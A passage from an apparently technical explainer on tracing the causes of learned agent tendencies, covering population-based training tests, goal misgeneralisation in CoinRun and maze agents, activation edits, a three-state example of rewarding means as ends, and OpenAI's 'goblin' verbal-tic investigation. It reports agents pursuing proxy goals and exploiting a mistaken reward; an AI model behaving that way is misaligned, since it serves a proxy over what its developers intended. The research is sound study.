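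The researchers built two small problems as *unit tests*, quick checks for a single fault. In the reinforcement-learning test, the agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect, and its reward depends on its current and previous choices.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the immediate reward but lowers the next reward by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if its discount factor is above 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0, so the agent should defect every time. It fails the test if it cooperates more often than it defects.

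A standard algorithm almost always passed. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often failed, and they failed more often when replacements were more frequent. A learner that has been cooperating usually gets 0, while one that has been defecting gets −0.5, so copying the most successful learners spreads cooperation, even though each learner still has a discount factor of 0 and the rewards are the same.

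Krueger and colleagues suspected two mechanisms and tested each separately. To test whether a longer time-scale was enough to produce cooperation, they used an outer algorithm that adjusted the learner to maximise its total reward over a set number of steps. Cooperation appeared, but only when the total covered more than one step. They did the same for a correlation between successive choices by removing the outer algorithm and using Q-learning with a discount factor of 0. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time.

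The Q-learning result comes from when the agent tries each action. Most of its defections follow a defection, and most of its cooperation follows cooperation, so it estimates the value of defecting at about −0.5 and of cooperating at about 0. These estimates favour cooperating, even though defecting would give 0.5 more whichever action the agent had just taken. Setting the discount factor to 0 was therefore not enough to make the agent ignore the future.

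The other unit test is a forecasting problem with two targets that both average 0. The best forecast is 0 for each, but forecasting more than 0.5 for one target makes the other perfectly predictable on the next step. Standard training again passed, but population-based training often led the learner to forecast more than 0.5.

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called *context swapping*, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of cooperating goes to whichever learner arrives next. The rewards remain, but the agent's choice no longer affects its own future, as when the endings in the lever game are made independent of the lever. Swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near its normal level in both tests, although small populations with very frequent replacement still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

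Swapping did not work in a larger simulation of news recommendation, where showing users an article increased their interest in similar articles and changed how often that type of user returned. Krueger and colleagues ran 20 trials with population-based training and 20 without, using matching seeds. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and made the mix of users shift faster. Because a more accurate recommender might itself cause more change, they also compared the two methods at equal accuracy. Population-based training caused more change only above 60% accuracy, and caused less at low accuracy.

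### A comparison agent

Another way to identify a cause is to build an agent whose cause is known. The investigator trains a *comparison agent* with the suspected preference written into its reward, adjusts it until it behaves like the unexplained agent, then makes the same changes to both agents' environments and retrains them. If the two respond differently, the unexplained agent probably does not have the programmed preference.

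In the ten-pull game, the ending rule should produce a premium of 0.80. The comparison agent could play the same game without the rule but with a penalty of 0.8 times the variance of each pull. Lever B has a variance of 1, so this agent's premium is also 0.80. The table shows the expected results of retraining each agent in two modified games.

| Game | Premium with the ending rule | Premium with the variance penalty |
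|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Five pulls instead of ten | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| B pays 3 or −1, with −1 as the payout that can end the episode | 0.80 | 3.20 |

A shorter game leaves less to lose when an episode ends, so only the first premium falls. Doubling the spread of B's payouts quadruples their variance but doesn't change the chance that the episode ends, so only the second premium rises. Two changes that each affect a different agent are more convincing than one, because a single difference could arise if one agent were less responsive to everything.

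Two studies described earlier provide most of what a real comparison would need. Delétang and colleagues' update rule adds about β/2 times the variance to an option's average payout, and Grau-Moya and colleagues' environment adds about β times the variance. An agent with β = −1 in the first study should therefore look about as cautious as one with β = −0.5 in the second. If an investigator retrained both agents with fair draws, the first should stay cautious because its update rule is the same, while the second should become almost neutral.

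### What each cause predicts

The next table shows what should happen to a tendency under each of the five candidate causes. "New learner" means a different algorithm that also masters the task. The last two columns cover cases where the investigator removes the suspected feature or reward term.

| Cause | New seeds | New learner | Environment changed | Reward changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmed preference | Stays | Stays | Stays | Disappears |
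| Accidental reward | Stays | Stays | Usually stays | Disappears |
| Environmental incentive | Stays | Stays if the learner responds to the incentive | Disappears | Usually stays |
| Algorithm effect | Stays | Disappears | Usually stays | Usually stays |
| Chance | Varies | Varies | Varies | Varies |

The first two rows are almost the same because a programmed preference and an accidental reward differ mainly in whether the designer intended them. Experiments cannot show what the designer intended, though the designer's notes might. A programmed preference can also be part of the learning algorithm, as in Delétang and colleagues' agents. Changing the algorithm then removes the preference, but changing the reward does not.

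The unit tests show why the third row needs its condition. The environment made cooperating beneficial throughout, but agents learned to cooperate with population-based training and not with a standard learner. An investigator who only swapped the learner would have classed the cooperation as an effect of the algorithm. Retraining with a reward that doesn't depend on the previous choice would correct this mistake, because cooperating would then have no advantage under either method.

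### When retraining misleads

One change can remove two opposing incentives. In Jarne Ornia and colleagues' example of an assistant whose user may leave, limited liability favours gambling and the loss of future rewards favours caution. If the investigator stops the user from leaving, both effects vanish, and the assistant's behaviour might barely change even if each effect was strong. To separate them, the investigator could still let the user leave but count the full loss in the assistant's reward on the last step, which removes only the incentive to gamble.

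A tendency can also have two causes, either of which is enough to produce it. Suppose an ε-greedy agent plays the ten-pull game. The ending rule makes A the better lever, but the algorithm tends to drift to A even without the rule. An investigator who only removed the rule would still see agents choosing A, and might wrongly conclude that the rule has no effect. Testing the original learner and a different one, each with and without the rule, would reveal the problem, because agents should stop favouring A only when both causes are gone. Measuring the premium also helps, since the rule should make agents give up far more reward to stay with A.

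A tendency may need two causes at once. Lee and colleagues' agents formed groups only if they had both companions and enough curiosity. Removing either one stops the grouping entirely, so we can't attribute a share of it to each.

The amount of computation needed is often the greatest obstacle. Testing five strengths of the ending rule with 20 seeds each takes 100 training runs, not counting controls. That is easy for an agent choosing between two levers but unrealistic for a large language model. A smaller model needs less computation but may not have the tendency. In the recommendation study, for example, a system with less than 60% accuracy would have shown no extra drift. Continuing to train the existing agent in the changed environment also takes less computation, but the agent may keep its old habit, as Prasad's impatient agents did.

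## Testing the trained agent once the incentive is gone

Retraining can show which feature of an environment produces a tendency, but not what each trained agent has learned. Suppose a lamp in the ten-pull game is on whenever a payout of 0 can end the episode, and it stays on throughout training. An agent that always pulls lever A may have learned to play safe while the lamp is on, or just to pull A. Both policies earn the same reward in training. A transfer test can distinguish them by putting the trained agent, with learning switched off, in a setting where the incentive is absent or reversed.

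### Reading a transfer test

The agent must be able to detect the change. Without the lamp, it cannot tell that the ending rule has gone, so it will keep pulling A whatever it has learned. The lamp lets it see a difference, but if the lamp was always on in training, the agent has had no chance to learn what the difference means. If it still pulls A, its habit has outlasted the incentive, though the habit might never have formed if the lamp had been off in some training episodes.

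An unfamiliar setting can also confuse an agent. If it starts pulling levers at random, it will pull B half the time, and an observer might conclude that it is no longer cautious. The investigator therefore has to check whether the agent is still competent.

| What the agent does | Likely explanation | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Drops the tendency and earns a high reward | It responds to the incentive, or to a cue that came with it | Change the cue and the incentive separately |
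| Keeps the tendency and acts skilfully, but earns less | The tendency has become a habit or a goal of its own | Train new agents in the test setting to see how much reward is possible |
| Acts clumsily or at random | It has lost competence, so the test is uninformative | Try a smaller change |
| Varies from case to case | Several influences compete | Find out which circumstances predict the choice |

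### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known transfer test uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then moved the coin to a random place. The agents still dodged obstacles and ran to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

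This is *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the reward. The reward function was correct throughout, but in the training levels "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Similarly, different reward functions can explain the same behaviour in a single environment.

Counting the coins an agent collects can hide the problem, because an agent that runs right will often hit a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained this way collected the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent collected it in 55.50%. The trained agent ran past coins it had missed, and it may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. For their baseline, Langosco and colleagues made the coin invisible and counted how often an agent would have touched it. Their agents missed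 visible coins somewhat less often than invisible ones, so they may not have ignored the coin completely.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the agents were much less likely to ignore it in the test. Running right in those levels would lose an agent only about 1% of the total training reward (0.02 × 0.45) if it missed the coin about 45% of the time, as the baseline agent in the *CoinRun* study did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find coins anywhere.

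"Go right" is also only one description of what the original agents learned, since they might have been heading for the wall at the end. To find out, Langosco and colleagues let the agent pass through that wall. It kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

The agent's network has an *actor*, which chooses actions, and a *critic*, which estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest just before the wall, and the presence of a coin made no clear difference to them. An investigator who looked only at the critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop there.

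Langosco and colleagues also propose distinguishing a wrong goal from lost competence by comparing how well each explains the agent's path. Suppose an agent takes 15 steps on a grid with four possible moves. If it chose each move at random, the chance of that exact path would be (1/4)¹⁵, or about one in a billion. If it were heading for one of 100 squares by one of 1,000 equally short routes, the chance would be one in 100,000, so a goal explains the path much better.

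On a small grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old position was goal-directed. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved randomly elsewhere. The calculation grows too large for complex games, so researchers still have to judge competence there by watching the agent.

### Preferences left over from earlier training

When several goals fit an agent's training, investigators want to predict which one it will pursue. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned to rely more on colour than on shape.

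*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) studied such choices on a larger scale, in agents trained on one or two goals in sequence. In each 8-by-8 maze, an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and lost 0.1 for each step that didn't reach it. Twelve agents were each trained on one object. Copies of these agents were then trained on a second object, which produced 96 more agents. The training mazes for all 108 agents contained only one object at a time, so earning the reward never required choosing between two.

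Brown and Young then placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, including some with new colours or shapes, for 100 episodes each. From these choices they calculated an Elo score for each object, as chess organisations do for players. If objects A and B have scores V_A and V_B, the agent should choose A over B with probability

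1 / (1 + 10^(−(V_A − V_B)/400))

If option A scores 200 points higher than option B, the agent picks A about 76% of the time. If B also scores 200 points higher than C, the agent should pick A over C about 91% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A.

The agents' choices were largely coherent in this sense. Scores based on three-quarters of the pairs predicted the favourite in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of almost 300 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. The reward did not require this consistency, but it need not involve sophisticated reasoning. An agent that was more strongly drawn to objects that more closely resembled the training goal would produce a similar ranking.

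Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted through the second. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent learned less about the second goal's other feature. An agent that trained on a red diamond and then a red cross came to value red even more, but valued crosses much less than an agent that had trained only on the red cross.

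Brown and Young explain these patterns with a simple model of learning. In their model, every colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training raises the values of the goal's features until their sum reaches a fixed level. The table shows the result if that level is 1, all values start at 0 and all features are equally easy to learn.

| Training | Red | Blue | Diamond | Cross |
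|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the third row, the red cross is already worth 0.5 at the start of the second stage because it is red. Training only has to add another 0.5, which it divides between red and cross. In the second row, nothing in the second stage lowers the values of blue and diamond, so those values persist. The last two rows show why the order of training matters when the goals share a feature. Brown and Young found order effects only when the goals did so.

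In the full model, agents can learn about some features faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. The model had an average error of 0.153 when predicting the choices of agents that Brown and Young left out of the fitting, compared with 0.368 for guessing. A version that used only the last stage of training had an error of 0.207, so the earlier stage matters. But a version that left out the order of the stages had an error of 0.155, so the order explains little of the overall variation.

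In these mazes, shape generally influenced the agents more than colour, whereas Langosco and colleagues' agent followed colour. Even in Brown and Young's study, the agent trained on a red diamond was influenced more by red than by the diamond shape. An investigator therefore can't rely on a general rule about which feature an agent will learn. Brown and Young used the same kind of network and learning algorithm throughout and trained only one agent for each sequence of goals, so their results give little indication of how much agents with the same training would differ.

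The main implication for an investigator is that a tendency, like the impatience of Prasad's agents, may come from an earlier stage of training rather than from the current reward or environment. Similarly, a language model can use a style on some prompts because it was rewarded on others.

### A maze agent that only sometimes wants the cheese

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find cheese in mazes. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined one of these agents in detail. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the top-right 5 by 5 squares of the maze. Going to the top-right corner therefore worked slightly less well than going to the cheese, because the agent still had to find the cheese once it reached that area.

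Mini and colleagues then put the cheese anywhere in the maze. A test is informative only if the agent has to choose, so they looked for mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. In just over 5,000 such mazes, the agent reached the cheese about 71% of the time. In many of the others it headed for the corner, and in some it reached neither.

Three distances partly predicted the agent's choice but left much of its behaviour unexplained. They were the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, and the distance from the fork to the cheese along the maze's paths. A statistical model using these distances predicted the outcome correctly in 82.4% of mazes, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese.

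The straight-line distance is the most revealing of the three. Cheese on the other side of a wall may be two squares away in a straight line but many steps away by the open path. For an agent that discounts future reward, only the number of steps should matter. This agent was more likely to go for the cheese if it was close in a straight line, even after Mini and colleagues accounted for walking distance. Seeing the cheese nearby seems to trigger the pursuit, which is hard to reconcile with the agent having a single goal and a plan for reaching it.

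The amount of variation needed in training also depends on the game. In CoinRun, varying the coin's position over the last fifth of the level was enough for agents to find it anywhere. In the largest mazes, the 5-by-5 region covers a fifth of each side, but the agent still often went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues found that agents trained with larger regions were better at finding cheese elsewhere, though they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

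### Eleven channels that follow the cheese

Mini and colleagues then examined the agent's network. About halfway through its layers, the network has 128 16-by-16 grids of numbers, called *channels*. Each number is an *activation*, which the network recalculates at each step from the current image of the maze. By inspecting the grids, they found 11 channels with high values at the position of the cheese. When they moved the cheese, the high values moved with it.

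A channel could track the cheese's position without affecting what the agent does, so they replaced the activations in these 11 channels with values from other mazes. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the values came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, but in only 11% when the cheese was in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent mainly by carrying information about the cheese's position, though they seem to carry some other information too.

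The researchers could also direct the agent to a chosen place by setting a single activation in one of the channels to a high value, out of 32,768 activations at that point in the network. The agent then often walked to the corresponding part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. It was easier to direct the agent to places near its usual route to the top-right corner.

To measure this control, Mini and colleagues calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves on the direct path to the target. Across the squares of 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Even with a probability of 0.65 for each correct move, an agent would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move only about 1.3% of the time, although it might still reach the target by a longer route. Putting real cheese at the target worked better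 than either edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese.

Another experiment changed all the activations in that layer. Mini and colleagues recorded them with and without cheese in the maze while the agent stood at the start, and called the difference the *cheese vector*. Subtracting it at every later step made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at a fork, but adding it had no effect. They made a similar vector for the top-right corner. Adding this one made the agent more likely to head for the corner, but subtracting it had no effect.

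### A belief or a motive?

Mini and colleagues describe the 11 channels as part of the agent's representation of its goal. However, the channels may only record where the cheese is. Editing a channel might then change the recorded location, while some other part of the network makes the agent go there. Similarly, moving a sign that points to a restaurant sends hungry people to the wrong place without changing their hunger.

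Some of the evidence supports this reading. When Mini and colleagues copied in activations from a maze where the cheese was far from the corner, the agent ignored the cheese, so high values in these channels are not enough to attract it. They also found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as preventing the network from perceiving cheese at that spot. This could explain why adding the vector does nothing, because a stronger signal that the cheese is there changes little for an agent that can already see it.

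One reply is that any motive in a network must consist of simple calculations, none of which looks like a motive by itself. On this view, the channels and the later layers that use them together make up the tendency to seek cheese. That seems reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the channels alone represent the agent's goal. This matters in practice because changing a record of the cheese's position can send the agent to a different square, but it would not make the agent avoid cheese.

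An investigator could test the distinction by keeping the first half of the network fixed and training only the later layers, with a penalty for reaching the cheese. If the agent learned to avoid the cheese while the channels still marked the cheese's position, it would be using the same record for the opposite aim, so any motive would have to be in the later layers. Another test would use a maze with two kinds of object. An edit that changed which object the agent chose, without changing the recorded position of either, would be better evidence of a motive than any of the retargeting results.

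*Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* describes a similar attempt in Craftax, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. Trying to redirect the agent through representations of its intermediate goals had little success. Further training of small subsets of the network's parameters worked better and could determine which rewards the agent maximised. This comes closer to changing the agent's motive than changing where it represents a goal to be. But training with a new reward can create a preference as well as reveal one, so the original preference was not necessarily in these parameters.

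### Several targets in a fixed order

Researchers have since extended the maze work to Heist, a game in which an agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, to open locks on the way to a gem. They then placed the trained agent in a maze without locks, where it could walk straight to the gem. It still went to the blue key first 93% of the time.

In this network, the same channels responded to all the keys and the gem, but at different levels, and their average activation rose as the agent collected each key. Adding a constant to every activation in one layer made the agent go for the green key first in up to 94% of trials, probably because higher activations resemble those from later in an episode, when the agent already has the blue key. If so, the edit changes the agent's record of its progress but not its preferred order, which is the same ambiguity as with the cheese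 channels. Most of these results come from one small network, and some of the edits produced activations outside their normal range.

### When a means becomes an end

The Heist agent continued to collect keys it no longer needed. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found the same problem in a game that rewarded agents only for opening chests. Each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were now useless. They sometimes tried to reach the pictures of keys in the on-screen inventory.

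In these games, the reward function rewards only the end, but the agent learns to pursue the means. Designers can make the same mistake when they write a reward function, by rewarding the means as if it were an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that in some environments, even slightly confusing the two leads to the worst possible behaviour.

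Their example has three states, which we can call the hall, the ladder and the prize. Suppose each attempt to leave the hall has a 1% chance of taking the agent to the ladder. On the ladder, the agent loses 1 per time step and can either stay or move on to the prize, which is worth 20 and returns it to the hall. If it always moves on, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 19, or about 0.19 per step. If it stays on the ladder, it loses 1 per step, which is the worst possible average.

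The ladder has a negative reward but a high value, because it leads to the prize. The table shows each state's true reward, its value relative to being in the hall, and a mistaken reward that adds 93% of the true reward to 7% of the relative value.

| State | True reward | Value | Mistaken reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ladder | −1 | 18.6 | 0.37 |
| Prize | 20 | 19.8 | 19.99 |

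The mistaken reward still makes the prize by far the most attractive state, but an agent that completes the cycle now earns 20.36 in 102 steps, or about 0.20 per step, while one that stays on the ladder earns 0.37 per step. The best policy is therefore to stay on the ladder forever. In this example, any mixture with more than about 6% of the value has the same result. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if the prize is large enough and the hall is hard enough to leave.

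Two properties make the environment this sensitive:

- The agent cannot often revisit the states with high reward.
- The agent can often visit a state that has high value but gives a reward well below average.

Without the first property, the error would do little harm. If attempts to leave the hall succeeded half the time, the cycle would take four steps and earn about 5 per step under the mistaken reward, so the agent would keep pursuing the prize. Without the second, for instance if the agent could not stay on the ladder, it could not collect the mistaken reward repeatedly.

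This confusion can easily arise when developers learn a reward function from people's choices. A person comparing two short clips may prefer the one that ends on the ladder because the ladder will soon lead to the prize. A common method assumes that people judge only the reward within each clip, so it attributes the preference to the ladder itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps in this forward-looking way, the learned reward can equal the value function, apart from a constant.

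Marklund and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the agent has to use a ladder to reach a key. An agent with a learned reward stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The theorem covers only the three-state example, and they leave a general version to later work.

The agent on the ladder and the agents that hoard keys need different tests. The ladder agent already behaves badly in training while maximising its stated reward, so the investigator can find the problem by calculating the best policy for that reward. The key-hoarding agents have a correct reward and do well in training, so only a transfer test reveals their habit.

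### What internal evidence adds

A transfer test can show that an agent ignores a coin or a piece of cheese, but not whether the agent noticed it. Looking inside the network can help answer that question. If the cheese channels mark the cheese in a maze where the agent goes to the corner, the agent has not simply failed to see it. Internal evidence can also suggest new behavioural tests. In CoinRun, for example, the critic's high values near the wall suggested that the agent might stop there, but a test with a permeable wall showed that it did not.

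Editing activations shows more than observing them because it reveals whether they affect behaviour. It also takes less computation than retraining. But an edit can push a network into a state it would never normally reach, and its response may then have little to do with its usual choices. Copying activations from another maze, as Mini and colleagues did, reduces this risk because the network produced those values itself.

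None of this shows where a tendency came from. A circuit that draws an agent to the top-right corner could result from the position of the cheese in training, a bonus for moving up and right, or an earlier stage of training with a different goal. Units that oscillate in time with a task likewise show how an agent keeps time, but not why it learned to.

The evidence about the habit's origin comes from a retraining test. Langosco and colleagues trained other maze agents with cheese in regions of different sizes, and the agents relied less on the corner when the region was large. This links the habit to the position of the cheese. Mini and colleagues identified the 11 channels in one network, and no equivalent comparison exists for them. Training more agents with the 5-by-5 region and different seeds would show whether similar channels appear each time.

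## Tracing a habit in a deployed language model

Langosco and colleagues could train new maze agents for each size of cheese region, but the developer of a large language model can rarely repeat a full training run. The model learns from many tasks with many reward signals, any of which could have caused a new habit. The investigator therefore has to start with the records of training and use, then decide which small experiments are worth running.

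OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes one such investigation in detail. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in metaphors, even when the conversation had nothing to do with them.

### Counting the goblins

*Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a *verbal tic* as an expression that keeps recurring although the context gives little reason for it. An investigator therefore has to compare the text with other writing that has a similar purpose and audience, because a high count alone is not enough to identify a tic.

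OpenAI first measured how often ChatGPT used the word "goblin" in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was overfamiliar, so investigators were checking its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked them to include both words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

This was weak evidence of a tic. OpenAI does not give the starting rate, and a very rare word can almost triple in frequency and still be rare. A popular fantasy game could also have raised the count. When OpenAI later checked other creature words, it found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate, but "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" had become tics.

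The next rise, with GPT-5.4 in March 2026, is more convincing because the investigators already had the words on their list. By then, some users were complaining that "goblin" appeared in almost every conversation, according to Gizmodo.

### One personality setting

ChatGPT users could choose a personality, which added instructions called a *system prompt* to the conversation. The "Nerdy" prompt told the model to be a playful, nerdy mentor and to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". The part OpenAI published does not mention creatures.

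Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". On average, they therefore had about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). The difference in the share of responses that used the word at all could be smaller, if Nerdy responses tended to repeat it.

OpenAI argues that a general internet trend would have spread more evenly across personalities. But people who choose a nerdy personality may also ask more questions about fantasy games. Running the same questions through every personality would test whether different questions explain the unevenness, without new training.

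A rougher test came in mid-March, when OpenAI retired Nerdy and GPT-5.4 Thinking began mentioning goblins and gremlins less often. If the users' topics had been responsible, the mentions should have continued when those users switched to other settings. If the prompt was responsible, total mentions of "goblin" should have fallen by about two-thirds, assuming the affected responses fell to the rate found elsewhere. The drop suggests that the prompt was responsible, though something else may have changed at the same time. It does not explain why the prompt had this effect, because retiring the setting did not change what the model had learned.

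### Comparing answers to the same task

Mentions of goblins had become more common over several releases, so OpenAI suspected that its training was the cause. During reinforcement learning, reward signals score the model's answers to each task. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that did not. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score answers with either word higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets.

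OpenAI does not give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces this percentage is 21, with 16 leaning towards the creature words. If the reward were unbiased and the datasets independent, 16 or more would lean this way about 1.3% of the time. Searching more rewards raises the chance that at least one reaches 16 by luck, to about 23% for 20 unbiased rewards. However, the investigators already had a reason to suspect the Nerdy reward, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

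OpenAI also doesn't give the average size of the advantage, but a small one could be enough. If each update to the model made mentions of goblins 1% more frequent, 370 updates would make them about 40 times as frequent. PC Gamer reports a rise of about that size, 3,881%, under the Nerdy personality between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4.

Comparing answers to the same task rules out differences between tasks as the cause of a higher score. For example, answers to folklore tasks might mention goblins more often and also score higher. But two answers to the same task can still differ in many ways, and an answer with a goblin is probably more playful throughout. Suppose an answer with a goblin scores 0.80 and a plain one scores 0.60. If an investigator replaces the goblin with an equally playful image and the score falls only to 0.78, the goblin accounts for 0.02 of the difference and the playful style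 for most of the rest.

Mentions of goblins could become more common whether the reward favours goblins themselves or playfulness in general, because training reinforces the whole answer, including words that merely accompany what the reward favours. The distinction matters when choosing a repair, because if the reward favours playfulness, a penalty for goblins may just lead the model to another stock joke.

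In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used rewritten answers to test reward models (networks that score answers in place of human judges) and language models acting as judges. For each answer, a language model first wrote a version with more of one feature, such as jargon, then rewrote that version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would apply to both.

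Across five features, the models preferred the exaggerated version in more than 60% of comparisons and disagreed with the majority of human judges in 39.4%. A strong preference was not always a fault. The models chose answers with lists 89.5% of the time, but lists were also the feature on which the reward models agreed most closely with people. They disagreed with people more than half the time about jargon and vagueness.

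Bharadwaj and colleagues traced some of these preferences to small imbalances in the training data. For example, when only one of two answers contained jargon, people had chosen the one with jargon 54.4% of the time. A similar imbalance may have led the Nerdy reward to favour creatures, but OpenAI does not explain why it did.

### Goblins without the prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked these mentions during training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. It concluded that the habit had spread from the Nerdy training to other responses.

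This evidence is correlational. The two rates would also rise together if another reward, or training data common to both, encouraged creature metaphors everywhere. The figures for finished models also differ from those for training. According to PC Gamer, mentions between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 rose by 737% under the Quirky personality, 265% under Friendly and only 64% under Default, and they fell under Efficient and Professional. If mentions had risen by the same proportion everywhere, the Default rate should have increased about fortyfold. Both sets of figures could be right, because one describes training samples and the other finished models in use, but OpenAI does not reconcile them.

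OpenAI also describes a second route through *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate example answers, some of them written by earlier models. An answer that earned a high reward and happened to contain the word "goblin" can become one of these examples. A model trained on it then uses the word more often and produces more such examples. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with "goblin" or "gremlin".

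The search shows that this loop was possible, but not how much it contributed, because a model does not necessarily pick up every oddity in its data. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a way to check this for multiple-choice questions whose wording may contain a clue to the answer. A model trained on the flawed questions and a comparison model both answer new questions without the clue, then the same questions with the clue attached to a wrong option. If the first model's accuracy falls further than the second's, the first model has learned to rely on the clue.

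Four short training runs from one saved copy of the model would distinguish between the two possible routes to the goblin habit. The investigator would count mentions of goblins in responses generated without the Nerdy prompt.

| Nerdy reward | Creature words in reused answers | What the run would show |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | Kept | Whether a short run reproduces the habit |
| Kept | Removed | Spread directly from the Nerdy tasks |
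| Removed | Kept | Spread through the reused answers |
| Removed | Removed | The effect of any other cause |

OpenAI's repair both removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered creature words out of the training data. If the habit disappears from later models, nobody will know which change was responsible. OpenAI's account includes no counts for a model trained after the repair, and Wu and colleagues found few comparable measurements of the newest models' verbal habits as of October 2026.

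The repair came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never launched with a Nerdy setting, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. The habit therefore no longer needed the prompt and, as in the transfer tests on small agents, appeared where the original incentive was absent. However, the two models differ in many other ways, so the increase cannot be attributed to reused answers alone.

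As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, it told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. OpenAI also published a command that removes the instruction, so anyone could give Codex the same tasks with and without it. This experiment would intervene only on the instruction, so it would measure how well the instruction suppresses the habit but would not show where the habit came from.

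### What kind of cause this was

Under the Nerdy prompt, the goblins look like a case of accidental reward, in which a reward signal favoured answers containing goblins although nobody wanted them. An engineer would stop rewarding them by changing how the reward scores answers. The caution in Chen's growth environment, by contrast, comes from the rule about ruin, so an engineer would reduce it by changing that rule.

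The Nerdy reward did not apply in other settings, so the goblins there need a further explanation. They could come from how the network generalises, from the reused answers, or from both. Chance may also have influenced which creature the model favoured. A different seed might have led to trolls instead, but nobody has reported repeating the training.

### Recreating the habit in small models

In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) recreated the goblin habit in small open models, using supervised fine-tuning instead of reinforcement learning. They told a model to mention a goblin in every answer and collected its answers. They then trained models to give those answers under a particular system prompt, and counted goblin mentions under that prompt and others. One of the training prompts was the first sentence of OpenAI's Nerdy prompt, word for word.

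In one experiment, some models first learned the goblin answers in the default setting, with no system prompt. The table shows how often goblins appeared, averaged over three training prompts.

| Training on goblin answers | Under the training prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default setting only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| System prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Default setting, then system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

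(For the first row, "training prompt" means the one used in the other two rows.)

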